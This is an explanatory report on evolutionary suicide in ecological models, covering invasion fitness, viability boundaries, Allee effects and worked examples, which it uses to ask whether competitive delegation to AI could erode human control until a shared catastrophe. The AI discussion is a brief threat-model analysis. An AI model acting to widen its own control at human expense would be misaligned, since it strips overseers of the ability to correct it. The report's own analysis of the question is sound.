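# Evolutionary suicide, and whether competition to delegate to AI has the same structure

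## What evolutionary suicide is and what has to be shown

Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection drives a population to extinction by spreading traits that help individuals against their rivals. The idea comes from evolutionary ecology, where biologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with mathematical models. It conflicts with the familiar view that evolution makes species better at surviving.

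The usual illustration is a stand of trees, described by Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*. A tall tree gets more sunlight and shades its neighbours, so selection raises the average height. But growing taller requires more wood, which takes energy that could have gone into seed. The trees may also take longer to mature. After many generations every tree is tall, and the stand receives the same sunlight as before but produces less seed. The trend may end in extinction, a conclusion Dieckmann and Ferrière trace to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's *The Causes of Evolution* (1932).

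In evolutionary suicide, mutation and selection take a population's traits up to and across a boundary beyond which the population cannot persist. A population that merely becomes smaller or less fertile does not meet this definition.

Most explanations of extinction begin with a change in the environment, such as a shifting climate or a new disease, to which the species does not adapt in time. When adaptation does save the species, biologists call it evolutionary rescue, which *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* (2024) describes as genetic adaptation that stabilises a population already on its way to extinction. Evolutionary suicide needs no environmental change. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, there are several scenarios in models where selection drives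 a population extinct in a stable environment. Faster evolution helps a species keep up with a warming climate, but it hastens extinction for a species on the way to evolutionary suicide.

Environmental change can also trigger evolutionary suicide. Selection may hold a trait at a safe equilibrium for a long time until a change in the environment removes that equilibrium, after which selection pushes the trait towards extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière call this induced evolutionary suicide, and they report a model in which milder conditions cause it. An environmental change shortly before an extinction therefore does not show whether the change caused the extinction directly or by triggering evolutionary suicide.

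### Gaining ground in a shrinking population

An individual's absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring it leaves, which determines whether the population grows or shrinks. Selection on individuals depends on relative fitness, which is that number compared with the number its competitors leave. The type with the higher relative fitness becomes more common.

As an invented example, suppose that each tree in a short stand leaves one surviving descendant, so the stand stays the same size. A taller tree appears and leaves 1.2 because it gets more light. As its descendants spread, the shade deepens. Once the tall type is common, a tall tree leaves 0.9 descendants and a short one leaves 0.7. Neither type now replaces itself, so the stand shrinks, but the tall type's share of it keeps growing because 0.9 is more than 0.7. A short mutant would leave fewer descendants than its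 tall neighbours, so selection would not bring the short type back.

A figure of 0.9 need not lead to extinction, however. As trees die, more light reaches the survivors, and the figure may climb back to one, leaving a smaller stand of taller trees. The trees die out only if something prevents that recovery, so anyone who claims that a competition is suicidal has to say what prevents it.

### The terms of the test

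Adaptive dynamics, the theory biologists use here, treats evolution as a series of replacements. Most of the population belongs to one type, the resident. A rare new type, the mutant, appears and either dies out or spreads, perhaps until it becomes the new resident. The resident has trait value *x* (its height, say) and the mutant has *x′*. The mutant's invasion fitness, *f*(*x′*, *x*), is its long-run growth rate per head while it is rare, in the conditions the resident has created. The mutant can spread if this rate is positive and soon disappears if it is negative. A resident at a steady population size has zero growth in its own conditions, so *f*(*x*, *x*) = 0. In the invented stand, growth per generation is the natural logarithm of the number of descendants, so it is ln 1 = 0 for the short resident and ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 for the first tall mutant.

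Mutations usually change a trait only a little. What matters is therefore the slope of invasion fitness close to the resident's own value:

*g*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x′*, *x*)/∂*x′*, evaluated at *x′* = *x*.

This slope is the selection gradient. Where it is positive, slightly taller mutants invade and height gradually increases, and where it is negative, height decreases. Where it is zero, height may stop changing, though whether it stays at that value depends on further conditions.

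Now suppose that a stand consisting only of trees above a certain height would die out. That height is the viability boundary. A mutant's growth rate among residents, which is its invasion fitness, can have the opposite sign from its growth rate among its own kind, which determines whether it is viable. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain that close to the boundary, a mutant may be able to invade even though it could never persist alone. It multiplies while the old type is abundant, but as it displaces the old type, it also removes the conditions its own growth depended on.

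In frequency-dependent selection, a type's advantage changes with how common the types are. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, may hold territories, guard mates or sneak matings. Territorial males do best where mate-guarders are common, mate-guarders where sneakers are common, and sneakers where territorial males are common, so no strategy is always best. Such selection can make what is good for an individual differ from what is good for its population. Nearly all models of evolutionary suicide include it, but evolutionary suicide can occur without it. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) constructed an example in which selection drives a population extinct even though the difference in growth rate between any two types is the same in every environment the population can produce.

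The Allee effect, named after the ecologist W. C. Allee, can prevent a thinned population from recovering. Individuals do worse when the population is sparse, because mates are hard to find or because predators concentrate on the few that remain. In one of Parvinen and Dieckmann's models, the births per head are *aN*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is population density and *a* is the birth rate per head approached at very high density. If the death rate is *d*, ignoring deaths from crowding, the population shrinks whenever *N* is below *d*/(*a* − *d*). If *a* is five times *d*, that threshold is 0.25. Below it, each death further lowers the survivors' birth rate. Many models of evolutionary suicide include an Allee effect for this reason.

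### From Darwin's confidence to two names

Darwin believed that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself" (*On the Origin of Species*, 1859, quoted by Dieckmann and Ferrière). But he knew that mating preferences can establish traits that lower survival, and Dieckmann and Ferrière presume that this was one of his reasons for distinguishing sexual selection from natural selection.

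R. A. Fisher's theorem of 1930, as traditionally read, predicts that a population's average fitness will rise steadily, but only if the fitness of each type stays constant. It seldom does, because an organism's competitors are a large part of its environment and evolution changes them too. Even so, according to Dieckmann and Ferrière, evolutionary biologists generally expected until shortly before 2004 that evolution would maximise some measure of fitness and, with it, a population's chances of survival.

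In 1932, Haldane called it a fallacy that natural selection always makes an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. He accepted the claim for rare and scattered species. But in a dense species, he argued, members compete with one another, and a trait that helps its bearer in that competition may prove "ultimately disastrous for the species". His examples included fossil animals that developed enormous horns and spines before they went extinct. He thought these armaments had probably caused some of the extinctions, but conceded that such cases were "all somewhat uncertain".

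He had better data on pollen. A pollen grain with a head start of a few hours usually fertilises the flower, so a gene that greatly speeds the growth of the pollen tube will spread even if it does moderate harm to the adult plant. In evening primroses, a plant whose pollen carried two versions of a gene in equal numbers produced 254 offspring of one kind and 93 of the other, because pollen tubes with one version grew more slowly. This is good evidence that competition among pollen grains can be severe, but not that it has ever driven a species extinct.

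Models in which selection ruins the population it acts on came much later, with Matsuda and Abrams in 1994. Parvinen and Dieckmann trace the name "evolutionary suicide" to Ferrière (2000) and "Darwinian extinction" to Webb (2003). Both names refer to the same process and are still used. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) uses "Darwinian extinction" for a simulated plant and its partner fungus. Under some conditions, each takes a resource from the other that does nothing for its own growth, because doing so weakens a partner that is weakening it, and both quickly evolve to extinction.

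### How the tragedy of the commons differs

Readers from outside biology are more likely to know Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, an argument that dates back to the 1830s. As Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) retell it in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, herders share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, but leaves less grass for everyone's animals. Each herder therefore adds another, and overgrazing destroys the pasture.

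Evolutionary suicide involves the same conflict between individual and group. *Averting evolutionary suicide from the tragedy of the commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2021) treats it as an extreme example of the tragedy. The tragedy of the commons also covers much milder outcomes. Rankin and colleagues call it a collapsing tragedy when competition destroys the shared resource entirely, and a component tragedy when competition leaves the group worse off but alive. Both occur in bees. When workers of the Cape honey bee stop helping and reproduce for themselves, too few workers remain and the colony collapses. In *Melipona* bees, more individuals become queens than is best for the colony, which survives but is less productive.

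Even a collapsing tragedy kills the population only if the population needs the resource to survive. Evolutionary suicide also requires traits that pass from one generation to the next, whereas Hardin's herders can work out for themselves what is to their advantage.

Rankin and colleagues class competition for height among plants as a component tragedy. Tall stands are less productive, but they persist. The trees therefore illustrate how competition can leave everyone worse off, but they don't show that it ends in ruin. Any argument that moves from "everyone is worse off" to "everyone is ruined" is likely to have the same gap.

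### The question about AI, and what a judge has to settle

Haldane compared the traits that arise from competition within a species to armaments, subsidies and tariffs, which absorb wealth that a nation might put to better use. His comparison is about waste, but competition to delegate to AI could do more serious harm. Firms and states are handing work and decisions to AI systems, and a competitor that does so may become faster or cheaper than one that keeps people in charge. In this report, delegation means handing over work or decisions in a way that also reduces human control over the systems. If every competitor has to match the others, delegation might continue until no one can prevent a catastrophe that harms all of them, including those that did nothing to cause it. Informed people disagree about whether the competition has this structure. The pressure to keep up with rivals supports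 the comparison. But firms do not breed, a careless firm may be the first to suffer from its own systems, and people can see a danger coming and make rules about it.

Someone who has to judge such a case, in biology or outside it, needs answers to five questions.

1. **Does the trait win against rivals?** The comparison is between a rare newcomer and the resident, in the conditions that the resident has created. That a trait is common, or harmful, does not show that selection favours it. The advantage also has to last all the way to the boundary.

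2. **Is there a limit beyond which all fail?** One has to show that a population consisting entirely of the winning type would die out. A smaller population, or a poorer one, is a different result, and so is a slow decline that leaves the end to bad luck.

3. **Has anyone observed it?** Evolutionary suicide appears in many kinds of ecological model but has had little attention from empirical workers, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019). Part of the difficulty, as Rankin and colleagues point out, is that a complete collapse tends to destroy what the biologist wanted to study.

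4. **What could stop it?** Competition may bring smaller and smaller gains as it intensifies, or ease off as numbers fall. Relatives may have an interest in restraint, and some animals punish cheats. Selection among populations may remove the ones whose members compete most ruinously.

5. **Does each answer carry over to firms and states?** They copy one another and go bankrupt or lose wars, which may or may not amount to selection in the sense that the theory needs. It matters who collects the gain from delegation and who bears the loss, and whether failures at single firms come early enough to teach the rest. Firms and states can also foresee a limit and agree to stay short of it, which no tree can do, though an agreement has to hold against the same pressure that made it necessary.

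## How to test whether selection favours a trait that destroys the population

With a small enough model, one can work out on paper whether a trait wins against its rivals and whether a population would die out if every member had it. Biologists had already found evolutionary suicide in models of many local populations linked by migration. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) showed that it can also happen in a single population. In their model, as Dieckmann and Ferrière present it, individuals compete by body size. Larger individuals suffer less from competition, but they put energy into growth that could have gone into offspring.

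### The model term by term

A rare mutant of size *x′* among residents of size *x* has the invasion fitness

*f*(*x′*, *x*) = *b*(*x′*)·*N*/(1 + *N*) − *d* − *α*(*x* − *x′*)·*N*

- *N* is the density at which the resident population has settled. The mutant is too rare to change it.
- *b*(*x′*)·*N*/(1 + *N*) is the mutant's birth rate. The function *b* is highest at an intermediate body size. The factor *N*/(1 + *N*) is the Allee effect again, with a value of one half at *N* = 1.
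- *d* is the rate of deaths that depend on neither size nor crowding.
- *α*(*x* − *x′*)·*N* is the rate of deaths from competition. The function *α* measures how much harm one resident does to one mutant, and it increases with the resident's size advantage. A mutant larger than the residents therefore suffers less than they do.

The slope of *α* at zero, written *β*, measures how much a slight size advantage helps. Dieckmann and Ferrière define *β* with a minus sign, which conflicts with their statement that *α* increases with the size advantage. Their results hold if *β* is the slope itself, a positive number, and this report uses that definition.

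This example uses invented values: *b*(*x*) = 5 − *x*², *d* = 1 and *α*(*z*) = exp(2*z*). Size *x* is measured from the most fertile size, so births peak at *x* = 0 and a positive *x* means a larger body. Between individuals of equal size, *α* is 1 and its slope is *β* = 2. An individual 0.1 larger than its rivals suffers about 18% less from competition with each of them than an equal would.

### Step 1: find the densities at which the population can persist

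Suppose that every individual has the same size. At a steady density births balance deaths, so *f*(*x*, *x*) = 0, which with these numbers means

*b*·*N*/(1 + *N*) − 1 − *N* = 0.

Multiplying by 1 + *N* and rearranging gives

*N*² + (2 − *b*)·*N* + 1 = 0.

If *b* is greater than 4, this equation has two positive solutions. The population returns to the upper one after a small disturbance. The lower one is the Allee threshold, below which the population shrinks to zero.

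| Body size *x* | *b*(*x*) | Steady density | Threshold | Selection gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 | 5.24 |
| 0.50 | 4.75 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 3.94 |
| 0.71 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.06 |
| 0.90 | 4.19 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1.99 |
| 0.99 | 4.02 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As body size increases, the steady density falls and the threshold rises, until they meet at *x* = 1. For larger bodies the equation has no solution, and deaths exceed births at every density, so the population dies out however large it was initially. The viability boundary is therefore at *x* = 1.

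At *x* = 0.99, just before the boundary, the population still has 44% of the density it had at *x* = 0. Just past the boundary, its only steady density is zero. Gyllenberg and Parvinen describe this kind of discontinuous transition as a necessary condition for evolutionary suicide.

### Step 2: find the direction of selection

A viability boundary does no harm unless selection takes the population up to it and across it, as Parvinen and Dieckmann point out.

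A slightly larger body has two effects on a mutant. It changes the birth rate by *b′*(*x*)·*N*/(1 + *N*) per unit of size, where *b′* is the slope of *b*, and it lowers deaths from competition by *β*·*N*. The selection gradient is the sum of the two. Here *b′*(*x*) = −2*x*, so

*g*(*x*) = −2*x*·*N*/(1 + *N*) + 2*N* = 2*N*·(1 − *x*/(1 + *N*)).

In the viable range *x* is at most 1 and *N* is at least 1, so *x*/(1 + *N*) is never more than one half. The gradient is therefore positive all the way to the boundary, and larger mutants keep invading. (The model has a second viability boundary at *x* = −1, where bodies are too small. The gradient is positive there too, so selection moves the population away from it.)

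The gradient weakens as the trait approaches the boundary. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the speed of evolution as ½·*μ*·*σ*²·*N*·*g*, where *μ* is the probability that an offspring is a mutant and *σ*² is the variance of the mutational steps. In the example, *N*·*g* falls from 13.7 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so evolution slows to about a fourteenth of its initial speed but does not stop.

The outcome depends on how strongly competition favours size. Suppose that *α*(*z*) is exp(*z*/2) instead of exp(2*z*), so that *β* is 0.5. The steady densities and the viability boundary stay the same, because *α* between equals is still 1. But the gradient now reaches zero at about *x* = 0.74 and is negative from there to the boundary. Evolution stops at a density of 1.94, about a quarter below the initial 2.62, and the population's survival is not threatened. A tester who knew only that large bodies win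 at first and that very large bodies are fatal could not tell this population from the one that evolves to extinction.

If size made no difference to competition, *α* would be 1 for every pair. Residents would then affect a mutant only through their density, which is the same for every type, so the type with the most births would win. Selection would return the population to *x* = 0, far from either boundary. Gyllenberg and Parvinen state the general condition that the mutant's fitness must depend explicitly on the resident's trait, not only on the environment they both experience. Parvinen and Dieckmann constructed exceptions in which populations fluctuate in cycles or chaotically. The condition holds where a steady density disappears by meeting a threshold, as happens at *x* = 1.

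### Step 3: follow a mutant across the boundary

Evolution has now brought the residents to *x* = 0.99, where their density is 1.15. A mutant of size 1.01, which is beyond the boundary, appears among these residents, which are still below it.

A resident's birth rate is 2.151, which balances 1 for ordinary deaths and 1.151 for deaths from competition. The mutant's birth rate is slightly lower, at 2.130. Its deaths from competition are lower by more, at 1.106, because it is larger than almost everyone it meets. Its invasion fitness is

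2.130 − 1 − 1.106 ≈ +0.024.

The mutant type therefore spreads. But in a population of only mutants, the growth rate per head would be negative at every density, with a maximum of about −0.010 at a density just under 1.

A mutant with positive invasion fitness can still die out. The first mutant may die by chance before it has any offspring, and *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (2021) notes that such events can stop an invasion. *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance* (Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues, 2002) describes another way an invasion can fail when a population has more than one possible long-run state. A mutant that spreads at first may push the residents into a different state in which the mutant cannot survive, so it disappears and the residents remain. In such populations, one has to follow both the mutant and the residents through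 the whole invasion.

In the example, the mutants continue to increase relative to the old type as they become common. Once they make up roughly half of the population, the average value of *b* falls below 4 and the mixture no longer has a steady density. The population then shrinks. It soon drops below the level from which even the old type could have recovered, and both types die out.

### Why the harm does not slow the mutant

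It may seem that a type which is ruining its population should at some point begin to lose. To see why it doesn't, compare the growth rates of the two types while both are present. Ordinary deaths are the same for both and cancel. The Allee factor *N*/(1 + *N*) multiplies both birth rates, so when the population thins, births fall for the two types in nearly the same proportion. Two differences remain. The mutant has a birth rate lower by 0.04·*N*/(1 + *N*), and it loses less to competition, by about 0.04·*N*. Its net advantage over the old type is therefore roughly

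0.04·*N* − 0.04·*N*/(1 + *N*) = 0.04·*N*²/(1 + *N*),

which is positive at every density above zero.

Suppose the density has fallen to 0.5 and nearly every individual is a mutant. The growth rate per head is about −0.173 for the mutants and −0.180 for the remaining old type. Both are dying out, but the mutants' share is still increasing. Their advantage shrinks as numbers fall, because a large body has fewer rivals to outcompete, but it does not reverse.

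The lower birth rate of large individuals affects only them, so it counts against them in the comparison with small individuals. The thinning of the population harms both types alike, whichever type caused it, so it has almost no effect on which type wins. The process would stop only if some of the harm fell more heavily on the individuals that cause it.

In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, the cancellation is exact. Consumers with different harvesting intensities live on one resource, and those with intensity *s* grow at the rate *e*·*s*·*N* − *m* − *m̃*·*C*. Here *N* is now the density of the resource, *e* is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring, *m* is the rate of ordinary deaths, and *m̃*·*C* is the rate of deaths from competition among consumers at density *C*. The difference between two types' growth rates is *e*·*N*·(*s*₁ − *s*₂). Both death terms cancel, so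 the more intensive harvester wins as long as any resource remains. Depleting the resource harms every consumer but only reduces the winner's advantage. In the version of the model where consumers compete directly, the steady state disappears at a harvesting intensity of about 4.28, and the resource and its consumers then die out together. In a model of the race to develop AI, a term for shared ruin cancels in a similar way.

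### A sexual population of many sizes

The populations described so far had one resident size and an occasional mutant. In a sexual population, reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, and individuals of many sizes coexist. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated such a population in what was, to their knowledge, the first analysis of its kind.

The simulation includes an Allee effect, so the birth rate per head is lower when the population is small. The rate is at most 1, and it is 0.5 when there are 200 individuals. The death rate is 0.2 plus a term for crowding. In that term, a rival's effect on an individual is 1 if the two are equal in size, and it approaches 2 if the rival is much larger and 0 if it is much smaller. The carrying capacity, roughly the number of individuals the habitat can support, is 2,000 at *x* = 0 and falls on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation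 of 1. Ten genes with equal and additive effects determine the trait, and each mutates with a probability of 0.001.

In one run, each gene could take any of a continuous range of values. The population started below *x* = 0, evolved past it, and died out when it reached the viability boundary near *x* = 1.5. For a population of identical individuals, the equations give almost the same boundary, with a steady population size of about 1,340 at *x* = 0 and about 160 just before the collapse.

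In the other run, each gene had only two variants. This made individuals differ much more in size, and the population stayed close to extinction for a while before it died out. In a varied population, the largest individuals cross the boundary first and reproduce very poorly. This reduces crowding, which helps the smaller individuals reproduce and, for a time, replace the losses. The less the individuals vary, the closer the population comes to extinction, so losing genetic variation is especially dangerous for a population in this position.

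If genetic variation runs out before the population reaches the boundary, evolution becomes much slower, though new mutations will eventually carry the population across. Variation also alters the selection gradient, occasionally by enough to turn evolution away from the boundary. Both runs used the same ecological settings, so they do not show how often that happens, only that neither sexual reproduction nor a wide range of sizes is enough to save a population.

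### How a test can go wrong

The quantity to measure is invasion fitness, because average fitness reveals no problem until it is too late. In the worked example, the residents' average growth rate is zero at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.99. Dieckmann and Ferrière observe that this rate must stay near zero over the long run in any population that neither dies out nor grows without limit. Fisher reconciled this with his theorem by supposing that undirected changes, such as mutations or shifts in climate, cancel the gains in fitness from selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière instead attribute the cancellation to the evolving competitors.

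Combining several traits into one figure for the whole population causes a related error. *Evolution by natural selection to extinction* (Parvinen, 2016) studies a model in which egg survival and harvesting effort both feed into a single growth parameter. Selection raises both traits. Higher egg survival can lead to chaotic fluctuations and then to evolutionary suicide. Higher harvesting effort only rescales the model, and extinction then happens by chance. A tester who tracked only the growth parameter could not tell which of these two processes was happening.

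A tester has to recalculate the environment for each new resident, because holding it fixed can make a doomed population look safe. For example, among residents at *x* = 0, with a density of 2.62, the mutant that would grow fastest has size 0.77. If the environment stayed the same, evolution would stop there, well short of the boundary. But once the whole population reaches 0.77, being that size no longer gives an advantage. The residents are now larger and sparser, the selection gradient is still about 2.7, and evolution continues.

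The environment includes other species, and holding their numbers constant in a test can lead it to predict a suicide wrongly or to miss a real one. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, re-examined a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams in which prey evolve to forage less because foraging exposes them to predators. As the prey become harder to catch, fewer predators are busy eating and more are searching. This raises the risk to each prey animal, which favours still less foraging, and the population may eventually crash. The crash requires the number of predators to stay roughly constant, for instance because they have other food. If they live on this prey alone, the boundary does not exist and the prey cannot evolve to extinction in this way, so a test that wrongly held predator numbers constant could predict a suicide that would not happen.

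Vitale and Kisdi also found the opposite case in a community of three species, in which the evolution of one prey species can let a second invade, and only then can the first evolve to extinction. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator that evolves towards a broader diet, which lets a competing consumer invade, and the predator then dies out. A test that includes only the species present at the start would miss both extinctions.

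If the resident population fluctuates, a mutant's growth has to be measured over the fluctuations, not just at the average density. Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, calculate how many offspring a single mutant leaves in each generation of the residents' cycle, then average the logarithms of those numbers. They use logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A mutant type that leaves 3 offspring per head in one generation and 0.3 in the next leaves 1.65 on average, but over the two generations it shrinks to nine tenths of its original number.

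Testing only small changes near the starting point can also miss the danger. In the example, a step of 0.02 from *x* = 0 lowers the steady density by about 0.02%, while the same step from *x* = 0.99 ends in extinction. Geritz and colleagues proved that this contrast is general. If a mutant is similar enough to the residents, the total population stays close to its previous state throughout the invasion, except near a trait value where that state changes abruptly. One should therefore expect a long series of harmless replacements on the way to evolutionary suicide. As the trait approaches the boundary, the guarantee covers only smaller and smaller steps, and a real mutation becomes increasingly likely to cross it.

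The guarantee does not cover large steps at any trait value. A mutant of size 1.01 could invade the original population at *x* = 0, with an invasion fitness of about 1.5, and the population would die out without passing through the sizes in between. If traits can change in jumps, a tester has to test large steps too.

Results from one starting trait may not apply to another. For some settings of the prey model, Vitale and Kisdi found both a safe level of foraging, at which evolution stops, and a path to extinction. Prey that start above a certain threshold of foraging evolve to the safe level, while prey that start below that threshold forage less and less until the population crashes.

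## How to tell slow decline, sudden collapse and self-extinction apart

Selection can shrink a population gradually, drop it abruptly to a lower level, or drive it extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière call these outcomes evolutionary deterioration, evolutionary collapse and evolutionary suicide. They illustrate each with a model in which larger individuals win contests but reproduce less or survive less well. The early stages look much alike, since body size increases and numbers fall in all three models. The models differ in how individuals fare once the population has become sparse.

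### A decline that never reaches zero

Matsuda and Abrams published two models of self-extinction in 1994. In one, prey forage too little and the population crashes. In the other, larger individuals suffer less from each rival, but the habitat supports fewer of them. This population does not crash, and Dieckmann and Ferrière use the model as their example of deterioration.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that the habitat supports 1,000 individuals of size 0 and that each extra unit of size halves this figure, so that *K*(*x*) = 1000/2^*x*. A mutant of size *x′* suffers exp(−(*x′* − *x*)) times as much from each resident as an equal would. If an individual in an empty habitat has a growth rate of 1, the mutant's invasion fitness is

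*f*(*x′*, *x*) = 1 − exp(−(*x′* − *x*))·*K*(*x*)/*K*(*x′*) = 1 − (2/e)^(*x′* − *x*).

Since 2/e is about 0.74, every larger mutant can invade. A mutant 0.1 larger than the residents has an invasion fitness of about 0.03, whether there are a thousand residents or ten. Selection for larger size therefore never weakens, and the population halves with every unit of size. The equations never produce an extinction, because half of a positive number is still positive. At size 7 they give a population of about eight. Eight real animals will eventually die out through a run of accidents or a hard winter, and Dieckmann and Ferrière report that Mathias and Kisdi (2002) obtained such extinctions when they simulated every individual separately.

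The result depends on how much each unit of size reduces the habitat's capacity. If each unit cut capacity to a third instead of a half, the ratio would be 3/e, which is more than 1, and selection would favour smaller bodies.

When evolution depends on new mutations, it slows as the population shrinks. In the example, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so if the fall from 1,000 to 500 takes one unit of time, the fall from 16 to 8 takes 64.

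Dieckmann and Ferrière place the stand of ever taller trees in this class. They allow that one may loosely call such a decline "stochastic evolutionary suicide", since selection shrinks the population to a size at which chance events can wipe it out. It is not suicide in the strict sense, because there is no tree height or body size at which the population must die out.

### A drop to a lower level

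A population can also have two steady densities for the same trait value, one high and one low. Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi (2002), in *Ecological Bistability and Evolutionary Reversals under Asymmetrical Competition*, studied a species of this kind. One reading of their model is that a predator with plenty of other food hunts the species. With the values they use, the growth rate per head is

*b*(*x*) − 0.1·*N* − *N*/(*N*² + 0.75²).

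Here *b*(*x*) is births minus ordinary deaths, which falls as competitive ability, *x*, increases. The second term is crowding, and the third is the risk of being eaten. That risk is low in a dense population, where each animal is one target among many, and peaks at a density of 0.75. Below that density it falls towards zero, a simple way to represent a habitat where some places are safer than others.

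As competitive ability evolves upwards, *b* and the steady density both decline. When *b* drops below 0.613, the high steady density, which has fallen to 2.85 by then, disappears. The population then falls to the low steady density of 0.42 and stays there.

Dercole and colleagues remark that a small change to the predation term would make suicide "almost unavoidable". If the risk per head is 1/(*N* + 0.75), it is greatest for the last few survivors, and the low steady density becomes zero. Solving both versions for the steady density gives these figures:

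| *b* | Density if rare animals are safe | Density if rare animals are most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.70 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.62 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

In every row but the last, the population heading for extinction is the denser of the two. Counting the animals would not reveal which population that is and, if anything, would make it look safer. Their fates differ only because of the risk at low density, which nobody can observe while the population is still dense.

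Evolution after a collapse depends on how selection acts at the new, lower density. The selection gradient in this model is *b′*(*x*) + *β*·*N*, where *b′* is the slope of *b*, a negative number, and *β* measures how much a slight competitive advantage helps. Animals face fewer contests in a sparse population than in a crowded one, so competitive ability helps them less and the reduction in reproduction matters more. With *β* at 0.33, selection therefore reverses after the drop. Competitive ability declines until *b* rises above 0.746, where the low steady density disappears, the population jumps from 0.85 to about 5.8, and the cycle starts again. With *β* at 1.6, selection favors competitive ability even among the survivors, and the population stays sparse. With *β* at 0.12, evolution stops before any drop occurs.

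The two thresholds are not the same. The population falls when *b* drops below 0.613 but recovers only when *b* exceeds 0.746, so undoing the last evolutionary step does not bring the numbers back. (Delegation to AI would share this feature if control were harder to take back than to give away.)

The mutant that triggers the drop spreads at first and then disappears, because at the resulting low density its extra competitive ability no longer outweighs its disadvantages. Only the old type remains, at a fraction of its former density, so examining the population afterwards would not reveal the trait that caused the drop.

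Dercole and colleagues suggest that such cycles could help explain the history of the Pacific sardine. Fish remains in sea-floor sediment indicate that the species spent more than 55% of its recorded past at very low density, in phases lasting from 10 to 200 years, with rapid switches in between. To test this conjecture, they propose checking the same deposits for whether body size changed along with fish numbers, which a purely ecological explanation would not predict.

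### Why self-extinction normally needs a jump

In both the collapse and the suicide, density changes abruptly at a particular trait value. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that, in a wide class of models without chance events, selection can drive a population extinct only through such a discontinuous transition. Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short proof for one trait and one population.

Suppose the opposite, that the transition is smooth. As the trait *x* falls towards a critical value *x*_c, the steady density shrinks gradually to zero. Close to such a point, population growth generally takes the form

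d*N*/d*t* = *r*·[(*x* − *x*_c) − *N*/*K*]·*N*,

where *r* and *K* are positive constants. The steady density is *K*·(*x* − *x*_c) when *x* is above *x*_c, and zero at *x*_c itself. Populations with a larger *x* are therefore the safe ones. The proof then needs three steps.

1. Put a rare mutant *x′* among residents at exactly *x*_c. Their density is zero, so the mutant grows as it would in an empty habitat, and *f*(*x′*, *x*_c) = *r*·(*x′* − *x*_c).
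2. A mutant identical to the residents neither gains nor loses on them, so *f*(*x*, *x*) = 0 for every *x*.
3. Close to *x*_c, one can treat *f* as a straight-line function of both traits, *f* = *p*·(*x′* − *x*_c) + *q*·(*x* − *x*_c). Step 1 requires that *p* = *r*, and step 2 then requires that *q* = −*r*.

The result is

*f*(*x′*, *x*) = *r*·(*x′* − *x*).

The selection gradient is *r*, which is positive. Selection increases *x*, and so moves the population away from the boundary.

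Evolutionary suicide requires a mutant that can grow among the residents but could not persist alone. Near a smooth transition to extinction, hardly any residents are left, so growing among them is nearly the same as growing alone, and a type that would fail alone also fails to invade. At a discontinuous transition, the residents are still plentiful just before extinction, so they can support a mutant that would die out without them, as they did in the body-size model.

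Self-extinction requires a jump, but a jump isn't enough. The population may settle at another steady level, as in the collapse, or selection may push it away from the boundary. The second case occurs in the prey model. When the number of predators is constant, some boundaries lie at high foraging effort and others at low effort. Vitale and Kisdi proved that, however births depend on foraging, selection can drive the prey across a boundary to extinction only by making them forage less.

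In these models, the jumps usually come from an Allee effect, which in the predation models means the loss of safety in numbers. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe another case, a species living in many separate patches. If small local groups shrink unless newcomers join them, the species depends on migration. But if migration is dangerous, selection favours individuals that stay at home. The migration rate then falls past a critical level, and the species dies out in every patch. A population can depend on altruism in the same way. In a model by Le Galliard and colleagues (2003), a population of highly mobile individuals survives only because they help one another, and types that help slightly less than their neighbours keep invading until there is too little help to sustain the population.

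### Ruin when selection maximises a fixed quantity

In some populations, selection ranks types in the same order whatever the conditions, so evolution maximises some quantity. Parvinen and Dieckmann used a model of consumers that live on one resource to show that such populations can still undergo evolutionary suicide. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had ruled out only the usual route, in which a stable steady state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

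In the version without direct competition among consumers, their growth rate is 0.9·*s*·*N* − 0.1, where *s* is again the harvesting intensity and *N* the density of the resource. Selection therefore maximises *s*. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but an Allee effect drives it extinct below 0.125. Consumers break even when *N* is 0.111/*s*, so each more intensive type leaves the resource at a lower level than the last. Ecologists know this pattern from David Tilman's work: among consumers limited by one resource, the type that can live on the least of it displaces the rest. The selection that makes consumers more efficient therefore also produces the worst environment in which a consumer can still survive.

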